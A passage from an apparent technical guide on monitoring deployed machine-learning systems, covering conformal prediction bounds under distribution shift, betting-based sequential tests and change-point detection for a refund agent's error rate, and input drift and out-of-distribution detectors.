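The rule also sets a minimum amount of data. If $p$ is larger than $K$, there is no error with that rank and the bound is infinite. A failure probability of 10% needs at least nine traces, and 1% needs at least 99.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new days. The retailer will collect one set and use it for months, and coverage with that set may be above or below 90%. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), gives the distribution of the true coverage for a single set. With 199 traces, it has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so coverage of 87% would not be unusual. A retailer that wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage can use a higher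 rank. The survey's simplest correction gives the 198th smallest error, and less conservative corrections exist.

### Tests on an aircraft and a car

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter manoeuvring to avoid hitting the ground. The rule required the aircraft to stay at or above 750 metres throughout the next two seconds, or 200 time steps. They trained a neural network on 1,520 flights, calibrated it on 5,680 others and allowed a failure probability of 5%. The error stayed within the bound on 96 of 100 test flights. The aircraft kept to the rule on every flight where the monitor had predicted it would.

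A second test used a rule with nearly the same form as R2. Whenever a simulated car strayed too far from the centre of its lane, it had to return within five seconds and then stay there for another five. With 200 calibration traces, the error was within the bound on 98 of 100 drives for one steering controller and 92 of 100 for the other. The target was 95, and a shortfall of three could easily be due to chance.

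These results come from the *direct* method, which bounds the error in the predicted robustness of the whole rule. Its bound is tight, but it doesn't show staff which part of the rule is at risk or when. The *indirect* method does, because it bounds the error in each predicted reading and then works out the worst robustness that these bounds allow. In its 2022 form, it divides the failure probability among all the time steps. For the F-16, that left 0.025% per step, which requires at least 3,999 calibration flights. Even with 5,680, the bound at each step was the largest error recorded at that step. The 200 drives were far too few, so the car was tested with only the direct method.

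### Allowing for a distribution shift

Calibration traces often come from a simulator or from last year, and the system in use may behave differently. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) extends both methods to tolerate a shift of limited size. One way to measure the shift is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A distance of 0.05 means that no event's probability changes by more than five percentage points.

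With this distance the correction is simple. If a bound covers 95% of errors under the old conditions, it covers at least 90% after a shift of 0.05. To tolerate a shift of $\varepsilon$, the retailer therefore aims higher by $\varepsilon$:

$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta+\varepsilon) \rceil.$$

For a failure probability of 10%, this gives:

| Tolerated shift $\varepsilon$ | Error used as the bound, with 199 traces | Fewest traces that give a finite bound |
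|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180th smallest | 9 |
| 0.05 | 190th smallest | 19 |
| 0.08 | 196th smallest | 49 |
| 0.095 | 199th, the largest | 199 |
| 0.099 | none | 999 |
| 0.1 or more | none | no number is enough |

With 199 traces, the method cannot give a bound for any shift above 0.095, because it would need a 200th error. More data can raise this limit, but only to just under 0.1. The tolerated shift must be smaller than the accepted failure probability, because a shift of 0.1 could make one day in ten worse than anything on record, and no bound taken from the record would cover those days. A retailer that wants 99% confidence can therefore tolerate only a shift of less than 0.01.

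The bound holds as long as the shift in the forecast errors is limited, and that shift is never larger than the shift in the traces. If the number of messages doubles but the model forecasts the queue as accurately as before, the bound remains valid.

Zhao and colleagues also improved the indirect method. They scale the errors at different time steps to a comparable size and use only the largest from each trace as its score, so they don't have to divide the failure probability among the steps. Without this change, the tolerated shift would have to be smaller than the failure probability divided by the number of steps.

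### Experiments with shifted data

Zhao and colleagues also use the F-16 as their running example, in a much simpler form. They took one simulated flight and added random noise to its altitude, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. They allowed a failure probability of 20% and estimated the shift in the errors at 0.142. With 2,000 calibration traces, correcting for this shift moves the bound from the 1,601st smallest error to the 1,885th. Over 50 repetitions, the direct method reached its target of 80% coverage only with the correction. The indirect method reached it either way, because its bounds were already wider than necessary. At a failure probability of 10%, correcting for the same shift would have given no finite bound.

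The more realistic test used a simulated Franka robot arm that picks up a small box and puts it down elsewhere. On the way, it has to show the box to a human inspector and stay below a speed limit near the person. The box started one centimetre further along in each of two directions, a small shift within a starting area 20 centimetres wide. That changes the distribution of starting positions by about 0.098, but the estimated shift in the direct method's errors was only 0.051. Zhao and colleagues calibrated on 1,500 traces and forecast 516 time steps. Without a correction for the shift, the direct bound was smaller. For the indirect method, they used a shift of 0.076 and shortened each trace to 25 steps to save computing time. Coverage again exceeded the target of 80%. They left out every run in which the arm failed to place the box, so the test doesn't show how the monitor performs when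 the arm drops it.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to groups of machines. Its logic adds operators for space, so a rule can require that a drone can always reach a ground observer through a nearby drone. The researchers simulated swarms of five, seven and ten drones, calibrated on 500 flights, and created a shift by lowering the swarm's reference speed from 6 to 5.9. The estimated shifts were 0.140, 0.077 and 0.145. Checking one flight of ten drones took about 0.09 seconds with the direct method and 7.8 seconds with the slower of the two indirect versions, because that version solves an optimisation problem for each reading.

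Zhao and colleagues then compared three forecasting models on the five-drone swarm, with a target coverage of 70%, and measured coverage of 78%, 69% and 87%. The least accurate model had the highest coverage, but its large errors had made the bounds so wide that the lower limits revealed little about individual flights. High coverage alone doesn't show that a monitor is useful, so a retailer should also count how often the verdict stays undecided.

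### Past working days as calibration traces

None of these experiments used an organisation's records. The method can be applied to R2 without new mathematics, but its assumptions present difficulties. Each past working day is one trace, so collecting 199 traces takes about nine months.

Working days are not independent. Cases left open on Monday are still there on Tuesday, and a faulty product can fill the queue for a week. Even if the bound fails on only one day in ten over a year, the failures may come in a run, and the risk on the day after a failure is then much higher than 10%. Correcting the method to tolerate a shift doesn't solve this, because the corrected method still assumes independent traces.

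The retailer also can't multiply its data by treating every reading as a separate trace, since readings ten minutes apart are closely related. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) requires episodes to be exchangeable, not the moments within them. It also distinguishes a guarantee for one randomly chosen time in an episode from a guarantee for all times at once. If the retailer makes a forecast every ten minutes of an eight-hour day, each with a 10% failure probability, almost five of the 48 may exceed the bound on average. To cover the whole day, the retailer can score each past day by its largest error, which gives a wider bound.

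The retailer has few past examples of the busy days that matter. Suppose the queue is above 200 at 14:00 on only 20 of 200 days. A monitor that was right on all 180 quiet days and wrong on all 20 busy ones would still have 90% coverage. The retailer could calibrate on busy days alone, but with 20 traces the bound is the second-largest error and can tolerate a shift of at most about 0.05. It could instead divide each error by an estimate of how hard that day was to forecast. This keeps all the traces and widens the bound on difficult days, but the guarantee still holds only on average over quiet and busy days.

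The size of the shift is usually unknown. To validate their method on the robot arm, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues estimated it by comparing 800 traces from the original conditions with 800 from the shifted ones. In practice, they suggest treating $\varepsilon$ as a tuning parameter. A retailer with 800 days of data from the new conditions would not need the correction, because it could calibrate on those days directly. Without that data, it has to choose $\varepsilon$ by judgement, and the guarantee then depends on that judgement. Tests for a shift can show that the chosen value was too small, but only after some days have passed.

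Two alternatives avoid choosing $\varepsilon$. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of traces from the new conditions to estimate how much more or less common each kind of trace has become, and weights the calibration traces accordingly. Before a sale, for example, the retailer could give busy past days more weight. The weighting fails if the relation between inputs and outcomes has also changed, as it would after half the team left, or if no past day resembles the new ones.

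The other alternative adjusts the failure probability after every forecast. In the version that the survey by Lindemann and colleagues describes, the next setting is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the last error exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and $\gamma = 0.05$, one miss lowers the setting from 10% to 5.5%, and each success raises it by half a point. This suits R2 because the true outcome is known after half an hour. It needs no assumption about how the data change, but it only makes the share of misses approach 10% in the long run, so it gives no assurance about this afternoon.

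### When people act on the forecast

A forecast that staff act on changes the outcome. If a manager moves two people to a queue after a warning and the queue recovers, the correct warning looks like a false alarm in the log.

As long as staff only ever help, the queue does better than forecast, so the lower bound remains valid on that day. The bound may fail if the manager treats "satisfied" as permission to send people home, because the queue may then do worse than on any calibration day with the same readings. Retraining on days when staff intervened can also teach the model that long queues recover, so it stops warning about them and nobody intervenes.

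A control system can act on a forecast directly. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) uses conformal forecasts to correct a learned throttle controller in a simulation of the F-16's engine. The program forecasts the airspeed for each throttle setting within reach, subtracts a margin for error and overrides the controller when the aircraft is at risk of breaking the speed rule. In the hardest test, which combined a different aerodynamic model with sensor noise, a capped throttle and a change of target speed, the aircraft met the rule in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 15 using a simpler filter and 12 using neither. The difference between 19 and 15 could easily be chance. The forecast-based corrections also made the aircraft slower to settle at a new speed under normal conditions, taking 6.3 seconds instead of 2.3.

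Beirami and Islam calibrated the margin on undisturbed flights without the overrides, so the conformal guarantee does not cover the runs in that test. The 19 successes measure how well the combination worked. The retailer would have the same problem on the first day staff saw the forecasts. It can reduce the problem by making staffing an input to the model, so that the forecast reads "with four people on the queue until 14:30", and by scoring the forecast only when four people were there. Once staff have settled into using the warnings, the retailer needs new calibration days that include their responses.

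## Testing continuously whether a model's error rate has risen

R3 limits the agent's wrong refund decisions to 5%. The retailer can check a queue forecast half an hour later by counting the open cases, but it has to estimate the error rate from many decisions. Suppose staff re-examine 100 randomly chosen decisions a day and label each one right or wrong, and that for now these labels arrive promptly. Every evening the retailer wants to know whether the labels so far are enough evidence that the true error rate is above 5%.

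### Why a daily significance test fails

An ordinary significance test is meant to be run once, on a sample whose size the analyst fixed beforehand. If the agent's true error rate is right at the limit, a test at the usual 5% level has a one in twenty chance of raising a false alarm. If the retailer tests each day's batch separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 working days rises to $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

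Testing all the labels collected so far, instead of only today's, slows the build-up of false alarms but doesn't stop it. Farran (2026) states in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any fixed-sample test applied repeatedly to an endless stream will eventually raise a false alarm, even if the model is perfectly stable. False alarms are less frequent when the agent's error rate is well below the limit, but a retailer that already knew this about its agent would not need the test.

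*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the problem on language models that score other models' answers. To check whether such a judge had changed, Li had it re-score items from a fixed set of 200 with human labels. A common industry practice is to compare a rolling window of the latest scores with the baseline and repeat the test at every new observation. On streams where nothing had changed, this practice raised a false alarm 75% of the time with one data set and 67% with another. A betting monitor, the method explained below, did so about 3% of the time, within its permitted 10%.

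One repair is to divide the 5% among all the tests the retailer will ever run. The shares must shrink fast enough to add up to 5%, for instance in proportion to $1/i^2$ on day $i$. The first day's test then runs at a level of 3% and the hundredth at 0.0003%, so later alarms need much stronger evidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) compared this correction with betting in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* and found it substantially more cautious, because it ignores that successive tests share most of their data.

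Another fix is to set the alarm threshold by testing it on old data. Li did this for Page–Hinkley, a classical drift detector, using 60 streams without a change. This kept false alarms to 8% and 3% on the two data sets. But when the judge changed to a slightly more lenient version, Page–Hinkley detected the change in only 8% and 40% of streams, compared with 97% and 83% for the betting monitor. Such a threshold is also calibrated only for streams of the length used in the test.

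### Betting against the limit

Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and, before each label arrives, bets that the decision was wrong. If it was, her wealth is multiplied by 1.95. If it was right, her wealth is multiplied by 0.95. At an error rate of exactly 5% this bet is fair, because

$$0.05 \times 1.95 + 0.95 \times 0.95 = 1.$$

At any lower rate she loses on average. Sustained growth in her wealth is therefore evidence that the error rate is above 5%. Write $z_i = 1$ for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The general form of the wealth after $t$ labels is

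$$W_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \big(1 + \lambda_i (z_i - 0.05)\big),$$

where the stake $\lambda_i$ is 1 in the example. She may change the stake from case to case, as long as she chooses it before seeing the label and keeps it between 0 and 20, so that her wealth never becomes negative.

*Ville's inequality*, from 1939, limits how lucky she can be. If the error rate never exceeds 5%, then

$$P(W_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time } t) \le \alpha.$$

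With $\alpha = 5\%$, the alarm threshold is 20. To see why, suppose she stops as soon as she has $20. Fair or unfavourable bets cannot raise her expected wealth above the $1 she began with, so her chance of reaching $20 is at most one in twenty. The 5% limit applies for as long as the monitor runs, however often staff check the figure. Statisticians call such a guarantee *anytime-valid*. It covers only false alarms, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the agent meets R3.

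How long a true alarm takes depends on how fast the wealth grows. At a true error rate of 10%, the logarithm of the wealth rises on average by

$$0.1 \ln 1.95 + 0.9 \ln 0.95 \approx 0.0206$$

per case. It has to reach $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, which takes about 145 labels, or a day and a half of checking. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) recommends the same rule, the logarithm of the threshold divided by the evidence gained per case, for planning a monitor. Smaller violations take far longer:

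| True error rate | Labels needed with factors 1.95 and 0.95 | Labels needed with the best bet for that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | Wealth shrinks | 3,000 |
| 7% | Wealth shrinks | 800 |
| 8% | 480 | 370 |
| 10% | 145 | 145 |
| 20% | 32 | 21 |

At a 6% error rate, the agent breaks the rule, but the simple bet still loses money because its stake is too large for the small advantage. Even the bet that does best on average, which multiplies the wealth by 1.2 after an error and by 0.989 otherwise, needs about 30 days of labels. A retailer that wants to detect a rise from 5% to 6% within a week therefore has to check more decisions.

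The best bet against 5% when the truth is 10% is the ratio in Wald's sequential test, with those two rates as the competing claims. Wald's test needs the second rate in advance, and the retailer doesn't know how bad its agent might become. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, set the stake from the past instead. For a 5% limit, their formula is

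$$\lambda_t = \max\left\{0,\; \min\left\{\frac{\hat\mu - 0.05}{\hat\sigma^2 + (\hat\mu - 0.05)^2},\; 10\right\}\right\},$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the average and variance of the labels before case $t$. The stake grows as the observed error rate rises above the limit and is zero while that rate is at or below it.

### Allowing for uncertainty in the baseline

So far the 5% limit has been a fixed number, although the 3% behind it is only an estimate. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their monitor for this situation. It works with any loss that has a known upper and lower limit, and for R3 it would run as follows:

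1. From the acceptance test, compute an upper bound $U$ on the accepted risk that is correct with probability at least 97.5%.
2. After each new label, compute a lower bound $L_t$ on the current risk. With probability at least 97.5%, all the lower bounds must be correct at once.
3. Raise an alarm when $L_t > U + 0.02$.

A false alarm can happen only if at least one of the two kinds of bound is wrong, so the probability of any false alarm over the monitor's whole life is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%.

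The lower bounds in step 2 come from a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with a chosen probability. For an ordinary 95% interval, this guarantee holds at only one sample size. To build the sequence from bets, the monitor runs a separate gambler against each candidate limit, such as 1%, 2% and 3%. Once a gambler's wealth reaches her threshold, the monitor rules out her limit and all lower ones. The lower bound is the lowest candidate that has not been ruled out.

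Suppose the acceptance test found 30 errors in 1,000 decisions. The exact binomial method gives an upper bound of about 4.3%, so the alarm requires a lower bound above 6.3%. By the same planning rule as before, detecting a true rate of 10% would then take about 370 labels instead of 145, and a true rate of 6% should never trigger an alarm. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder method that ignores how rare the errors are, gives an upper bound of 7.3%, which raises the threshold to 9.3%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also found in simulations that bounds accounting for the variance detect harmful changes much earlier. The retailer can also treat 5% as an absolute limit, which their method allows, or check more decisions at acceptance.

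The quantity that $L_t$ bounds needs some care if the error rate keeps changing. It is then the *running risk*, the average over all cases so far:

$$\bar{R}_t = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} R_i,$$

where $R_i$ is the expected loss on case $i$. The lower bound built from bets assumes that the error rate stays constant after deployment. For a drifting rate, Podkopaev and Ramdas switch to another bound, which is valid for the running risk and, in their comparisons, generally looser than the betting bound only while there are few labels. Both versions need true labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend the method to a few true labels supplemented by many machine-made ones.

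### Harmful and harmless shifts

An error-rate monitor does not respond to harmless shifts in the inputs, such as new questions about furniture that the agent answers as well as the old ones.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this with images. They trained a small neural network on clean handwritten digits, then showed it distorted ones, with an alarm set to tolerate a rise of ten percentage points in the error rate. Some of the distortions were harmless to the network. Only moving the digit within the frame consistently raised an alarm, although this is arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. Five separately trained networks gave the same result. In a second test, the model named a set of possible labels for each photograph and was supposed to include the right one 90% of the time. They added fog of three strengths to the photographs, and only the thickest consistently raised an alarm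 at a tolerance of five points.

A comparison test looked for any change in the data's pattern, whether or not it mattered. It behaved much the same during a slow drift that hardly affected the classifier's performance and during one that badly damaged it. When a harmful shift was present from the first case, the test didn't react at all, because the data were consistently bad and there was no change to detect. For R3, comparison with a fixed limit is clearly more useful.

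Evidence from language models is similar. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) replayed recorded scores from Qwen2.5 models in a system that answers from retrieved documents. Within 5,000 queries, every stream with a harmful change raised an alarm, and no stream with a harmless change or no change did.

These monitors measure harm as an average, which can hide a serious failure in one kind of case. If 5% of refund requests concern furniture and the agent's error rate on them jumps from 3% to 40%, the overall rate rises only to 4.85%. When Li confined a drop in quality to one topic, a monitor of the pooled scores never detected it, however many answers the expensive judge scored. Separate monitors for each topic detected it at the same cost. The retailer could monitor each of its main product groups separately, with a higher threshold on each monitor to limit the total number of false alarms.

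### A long good history delays the alarm

In most of these image tests, the shift was there from the start. A deployed agent is more likely to work well for months and then fail. Suppose it makes 3% errors over the first 10,000 checked decisions, which is 100 days of labels, and then a faulty update raises the rate to 10%. The running average doesn't pass 5% until 4,000 cases later:

$$\frac{300 + 400}{10{,}000 + 4{,}000} = 5\%.$$

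A monitor of the running risk cannot be expected to raise an alarm before then, and an alarm during those 40 days counts as false under the guarantee.

The simple bet does even worse. At an error rate of 3%, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth falls by about 0.03 per case, so after 10,000 cases her dollar has shrunk to roughly $10^{-129}$ dollars. If the error rate then rises to 10%, she needs about 14,600 more cases, or almost five months, to reach $20, compared with 145 cases if she had started with one dollar when the rate rose.

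The adaptive stake mostly avoids these losses, because she stops betting while the past average is under the limit. But that average also stays under the limit for the first 4,000 bad cases, so she places no bets on the cases that contain the evidence. Timans and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which their bound on the worst-case delay grows in proportion to the number of cases before the change.

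### Restarting the bet

The remedy is *change-point detection*, which looks for a moment after which the evidence turned bad, rather than testing whether all the evidence since launch shows that the limit has been broken. In principle, a new gambler starts with $1 at every case, and the monitor raises an alarm when any gambler's money reaches a set threshold. The gambler who starts just after the faulty update has no earlier losses to recover.

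Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, show that the monitor doesn't have to keep thousands of separate accounts. If $B_n$ is the factor for case $n$, here 1.95 or 0.95, then the wealth of the richest gambler is

$$M_n = B_n \cdot \max(M_{n-1}, 1),$$

and the combined wealth of all the gamblers is

$$S_n = B_n \cdot (S_{n-1} + 1).$$

Both start at zero, and each update takes one line of code. Shin and colleagues recommend the combined wealth when the retailer lacks a reliable model of normal operation. With the same threshold, it never raises an alarm later than the other version and has the same proven limit on false alarms.

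That limit is weaker than Ville's inequality. With so many gamblers, one of them will eventually get lucky, so a false alarm is practically certain in the long run. The threshold controls the *average run length*, which is the expected number of cases before the first false alarm. A threshold of 20 guarantees only an average of at least 20 cases, which is too few to be useful. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000, the threshold has to be 10,000. Even then, if false alarms come at a steady rate, there is roughly a 10% chance of one in the first 1,000 cases.

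The retailer can use restarts and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm by giving later gamblers less money to start with. Shin and colleagues show that the 5% guarantee holds if the starting amounts total at most $1. For example, the gambler who starts at case $j$ could receive $1/(j(j+1))$ dollars. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026), a review, warns that without some such adjustment, the anytime guarantee of a single bet does not carry over to restarted bets. However, the adjustment makes the detection delay grow slowly with the monitor's age.

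For the jump from 3% to 10% after 10,000 cases, the planning rule gives these approximate delays:

| Monitor | Limit on false alarms | Labels until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Single bet, threshold 20 | At most a 5% chance of one, ever | 14,600 |
| Restarts with shrinking starting amounts, threshold 20 | At most a 5% chance of one, ever | 1,040 |
| Restarts with $1 each, threshold 10,000 | At least 10,000 cases on average before the first | 450 |

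At 100 labels a day, the last option detects the faulty update in under a week and, in the worst case, raises a false alarm about every 100 days. That seems a good trade-off if staff can investigate an alarm in an afternoon. If every alarm takes the agent out of service, the second option may be better.

Shin and colleagues tested their method on the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that improved sharply after LeBron James returned in 2014. They used the points difference in each game to detect a change from an average of −1 or less to an average above 1. The method assumed only that no game ends with a difference of more than 80 points. They set the monitor to run for an average of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons, before a false alarm, and it detected the change during the 2014–15 season.

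This approach needs a limit on the acceptable error rate, which R3 supplies. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) describes a monitor that works without one. It computes one confidence sequence forwards from the first case and another backwards from the latest, and raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap. The expected delay doesn't grow with the length of the history, whereas with a forward sequence alone it grows roughly with the square root of that length. In one simulated run, an average moved from 0 to 0.4 after 800 readings, and the alarm came 464 readings later. Halving the size of a change roughly quadruples the delay. The drawback for R3 is that the monitor would eventually raise an alarm if the error rate rose from 1% to 4%, which the rule allows.

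### Tests under shifts of unknown form

A deployed model's error rate can rise gradually or in steps, not only in a single jump. Timans and colleagues tested the betting monitor on three streams in which the error rate rose in different ways. In the first, an image classifier had to flag pictures of an unfamiliar kind, and the share of these pictures rose in steps. In the second, a model identified land use from satellite images taken in later years than its training data. In the third, a model estimated the wear of a ship's gas turbine as the turbine slowly deteriorated. The risk limit and the permitted chance of a false alarm were both 10%.

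The table compares the betting monitor with a simple rule that raises an alarm when the average loss so far exceeds 10%. Both ran on the whole history and on sliding windows of recent cases. Each entry gives the average delay, measured in cases. The figure in brackets is the share of the model's candidate settings for which false alarms exceeded the permitted 10%.

| Data | Simple average, whole history | Simple average, last 50 cases | Betting, whole history | Betting, last 50 cases |
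|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar pictures | 408 (4%) | 77 (71%) | 563 (0%) | 349 (0%) |
| Satellite images | 166 (2%) | 101 (6%) | 262 (0%) | 239 (0%) |
| Gas turbine | 1,373 (0%) | 146 (9%) | 1,416 (0%) | 394 (0%) |

The simple average is always faster, but partly because a premature alarm counts as a negative delay. With a short window, the simple average is unusable on the first stream. The betting monitor raised no false alarms in any of these tests. It was also quicker than a variance-based monitor related to the one by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which took 807, 324 and 3,527 cases on the whole histories. The delays varied widely, though, and on the satellite images the standard deviation of the betting monitor's delay was larger than its average.

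The window helped most on the turbine data, which began with a long healthy period. The guarantee from Ville's inequality still holds if the window only limits which past cases are used to choose the stake. If the window also deletes old bets from the wealth, the betting in effect restarts, and the guarantee no longer covers an unlimited period. Timans and colleagues warn that short windows raise the chance of false alarms. They found none in 50 runs of each experiment, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that a monitor running for years would avoid them.

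Proven limits on false alarms also fail if the data don't meet their assumptions. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), restarted monitors like those Shin and colleagues propose raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real forecasting data, at every threshold tested. The paper recommends running the finished monitor on clean data first and reporting how often it raises an alarm. The retailer could replay the labels from a few months when it was satisfied with the agent. If the monitor repeatedly raises alarms on those labels, raising the threshold is probably not the right fix.

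After a genuine alarm and a repair, the test has to restart, because its wealth was accumulated on the old agent. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of posts about the chatbot, uses a betting test to track the error rate of the program that sorts the posts, and an alarm triggers an update of the program and a fresh test. The baseline also needs renewing. When *Certified Adaptive Refresh* replaced one language model with a smaller one and kept the settings calibrated on the old model, the miss rate rose to 16.4%, against a target of 10%. Calibrating the new model on fresh data kept it at 9.9%. The retailer therefore needs a new acceptance test for every new version of the agent, since the 3% in R3 applies only to the version on which it was measured.

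## Monitoring when true outcomes are late or missing

The monitors for R3 need a label marking each checked decision as right or wrong. A bank may wait years to learn whether a loan was a mistake, and a retailer that refuses a refund may never find out whether the refund was due. The model's inputs are available immediately, so monitoring usually starts with them.

### Comparing current inputs with past ones

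The *population stability index* compares how cases fall into categories now with how they did in a reference period. If category $i$ had a share $p_i$ then and has a share $q_i$ now, the index is

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Suppose half of the retailer's refund requests used to come by chat and half by email, and chat now makes up 60%. The index is

$$0.1 \times \ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + (-0.1) \times \ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04.$$

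Under a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. The rule does not account for sample size. With ten categories and only 100 new cases, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09, even if the reference sample is very large. A category that was empty in the reference period, such as furniture before the retailer sold any, makes the index infinite unless the analyst merges it with another category or adds a small constant.

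For numbers such as refund amounts, the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* avoids the choice of categories. Let $F(x)$ be the share of amounts that are at most $x$. The test uses the largest gap between the old and new curves:

$$D = \max_x \big|F_{\text{new}}(x) - F_{\text{old}}(x)\big|.$$

If 70% of refunds used to be $50 or less and only 55% are now, $D$ is at least 0.15. With 100 refunds in each sample, a gap has to exceed about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level. With 10,000 in each, a gap of 0.019 is enough, so a large retailer will get significant results for changes that don't matter. False alarms also accumulate if the test is repeated every day, as they do with repeated tests of the error rate.

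These statistics need little enough computation to run live. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a phishing filter that used both, along with other measures, and detected drift within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second. Choosing a measure takes more thought. The review also covers Augur, a tool that lets a team introduce artificial drift before deployment and compare each measure with the resulting change in performance. Some measures gave an early warning, while others built up steadier evidence of a lasting decline.

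A drift alarm doesn't identify what caused the drift. Refund amounts might jump because of Christmas, or because a faulty program reads cents as dollars. One remedy in the review is a causal map of the business and its software, which lets a program trace a change to its likely source.

### Why drift and errors can come apart

Suppose the cases fall into groups, where group $g$ has a share $p_g$ of the cases and an error rate $r_g$. The overall error rate is

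$$R = \sum_g p_g\, r_g.$$

An input monitor tracks only the shares. If the agent's error rate is 3% in both chat and email, the move to 60% chat leaves $R$ at 3%. If the rate is 4% in chat and 2% in email, $R$ rises from 3% to 3.2%. The index is 0.04 in both cases. A shorter return period can raise the error rates without changing the shares, in which case the index stays at zero.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence of how often drift is harmless in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They removed most examples of one group from a model's training data, then gradually brought that group back in the simulated deployment. They did this repeatedly for many groups in four data sets, producing 7,273 shifts. Although they had designed these shifts to expose weaknesses, a test with access to the true errors detected a rise in the average error in only 1,218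 of them, or 17%. Some of the other shifts may have caused rises too small to detect. If an input monitor had raised an alarm at every shift, about five out of six alarms would have sent staff to investigate a model with no detectable rise in its average error.

### Detecting single unfamiliar inputs

Both drift statistics need a batch of cases, but an *out-of-distribution detector* checks one input at a time and flags those unlike the training data. The simplest kind flags an input when the model's highest class probability is low. Others use the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and answer. A nearest-neighbour detector stores the activations for the training examples and measures how far a new input's activations are from the closest stored set. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (2021) instead fits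 a probability model to the network's hidden features and flags any input to which that model assigns probability zero.

Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, treat such detectors as runtime monitors. Without labels, a monitor can't check whether a diagnosis from a scan is correct, so it checks a substitute, such as whether the scan resembles those in the training data. Their overview lists established detectors for images but has many gaps elsewhere. For text, for example, they found no suitable monitor for attacks that recover private training data.

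In *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (2025), Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues tested six detectors on five collections of images. They trained networks on images from some settings and tested them on images from others. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unfamiliar images it flags and the share of familiar images it lets through, so guessing scores 0.5.

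| Images | Model's accuracy, familiar images | Model's accuracy, unfamiliar images | Best detector | Its balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 91% | 31% | Nearest neighbour | 0.89 |
| Objects in natural settings | 94% | 24–27% | Highest class probability | 0.90 |
| Office objects, by camera | 39% | 5% | Separate generative model | 0.89 |
| Household objects, by picture style | 40% | 11–30% | Size of the network's gradient | 0.61 |
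| Polyps in the bowel | 87% | 33–74% | Nearest neighbour | 0.75 |

Across all detectors and collections, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.90. The generative model was best for office objects, at 0.89, but scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on the other four collections. A team therefore has to test several detectors on examples of the shifts it expects to find out which one to use.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues then used the detectors to estimate the model's accuracy without labels. The share of inputs that a detector flags is a poor guide to the share that is unfamiliar, because it flags some familiar inputs and misses some unfamiliar ones. If it flags a share $s$ of unfamiliar inputs, a share $f$ of familiar ones and a share $t$ of all inputs, the unfamiliar share is

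$$u = \frac{t - f}{s - f}.$$

Suppose the retailer's detector has $s = 80\%$ and $f = 10\%$, and flags $t = 24\%$ of this week's requests. Then $u = 20\%$ of the requests are unfamiliar. If the agent gets 3% of familiar requests and 15% of unfamiliar ones wrong, its estimated error rate is $0.8 \times 3\% + 0.2 \times 15\% = 5.4\%$, which is above R3's limit. With a weak detector, $s - f$ is small, so an error in $t$ produces a much larger error in $u$. For the household objects, even with the best detector, an error of one percentage point in $t$ would produce an error of about 4.5 points in $u$.

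In simulated deployments, the estimated accuracy was typically within 1 to 10 percentage points of the true accuracy. Assuming that accuracy had stayed at its pre-deployment level worked about as well when unfamiliar images were rare, but when they were common, the error was often at least ten times as large. The estimate is useful for wildlife cameras, where accuracy fell by 60 points, but too rough for R3, which allows a rise of only 2 points.

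The method also uses a single accuracy figure for all unfamiliar inputs. Among the household objects, the model was right on 30% of product photographs but only 11% of clip art, so a figure from one would be wrong for the other. Most of the simulations used batches that were either entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar, and the errors were much larger in mixed batches. A retailer receives a mix of both, so it would have to check requests one at a time, which usually makes detection less accurate.

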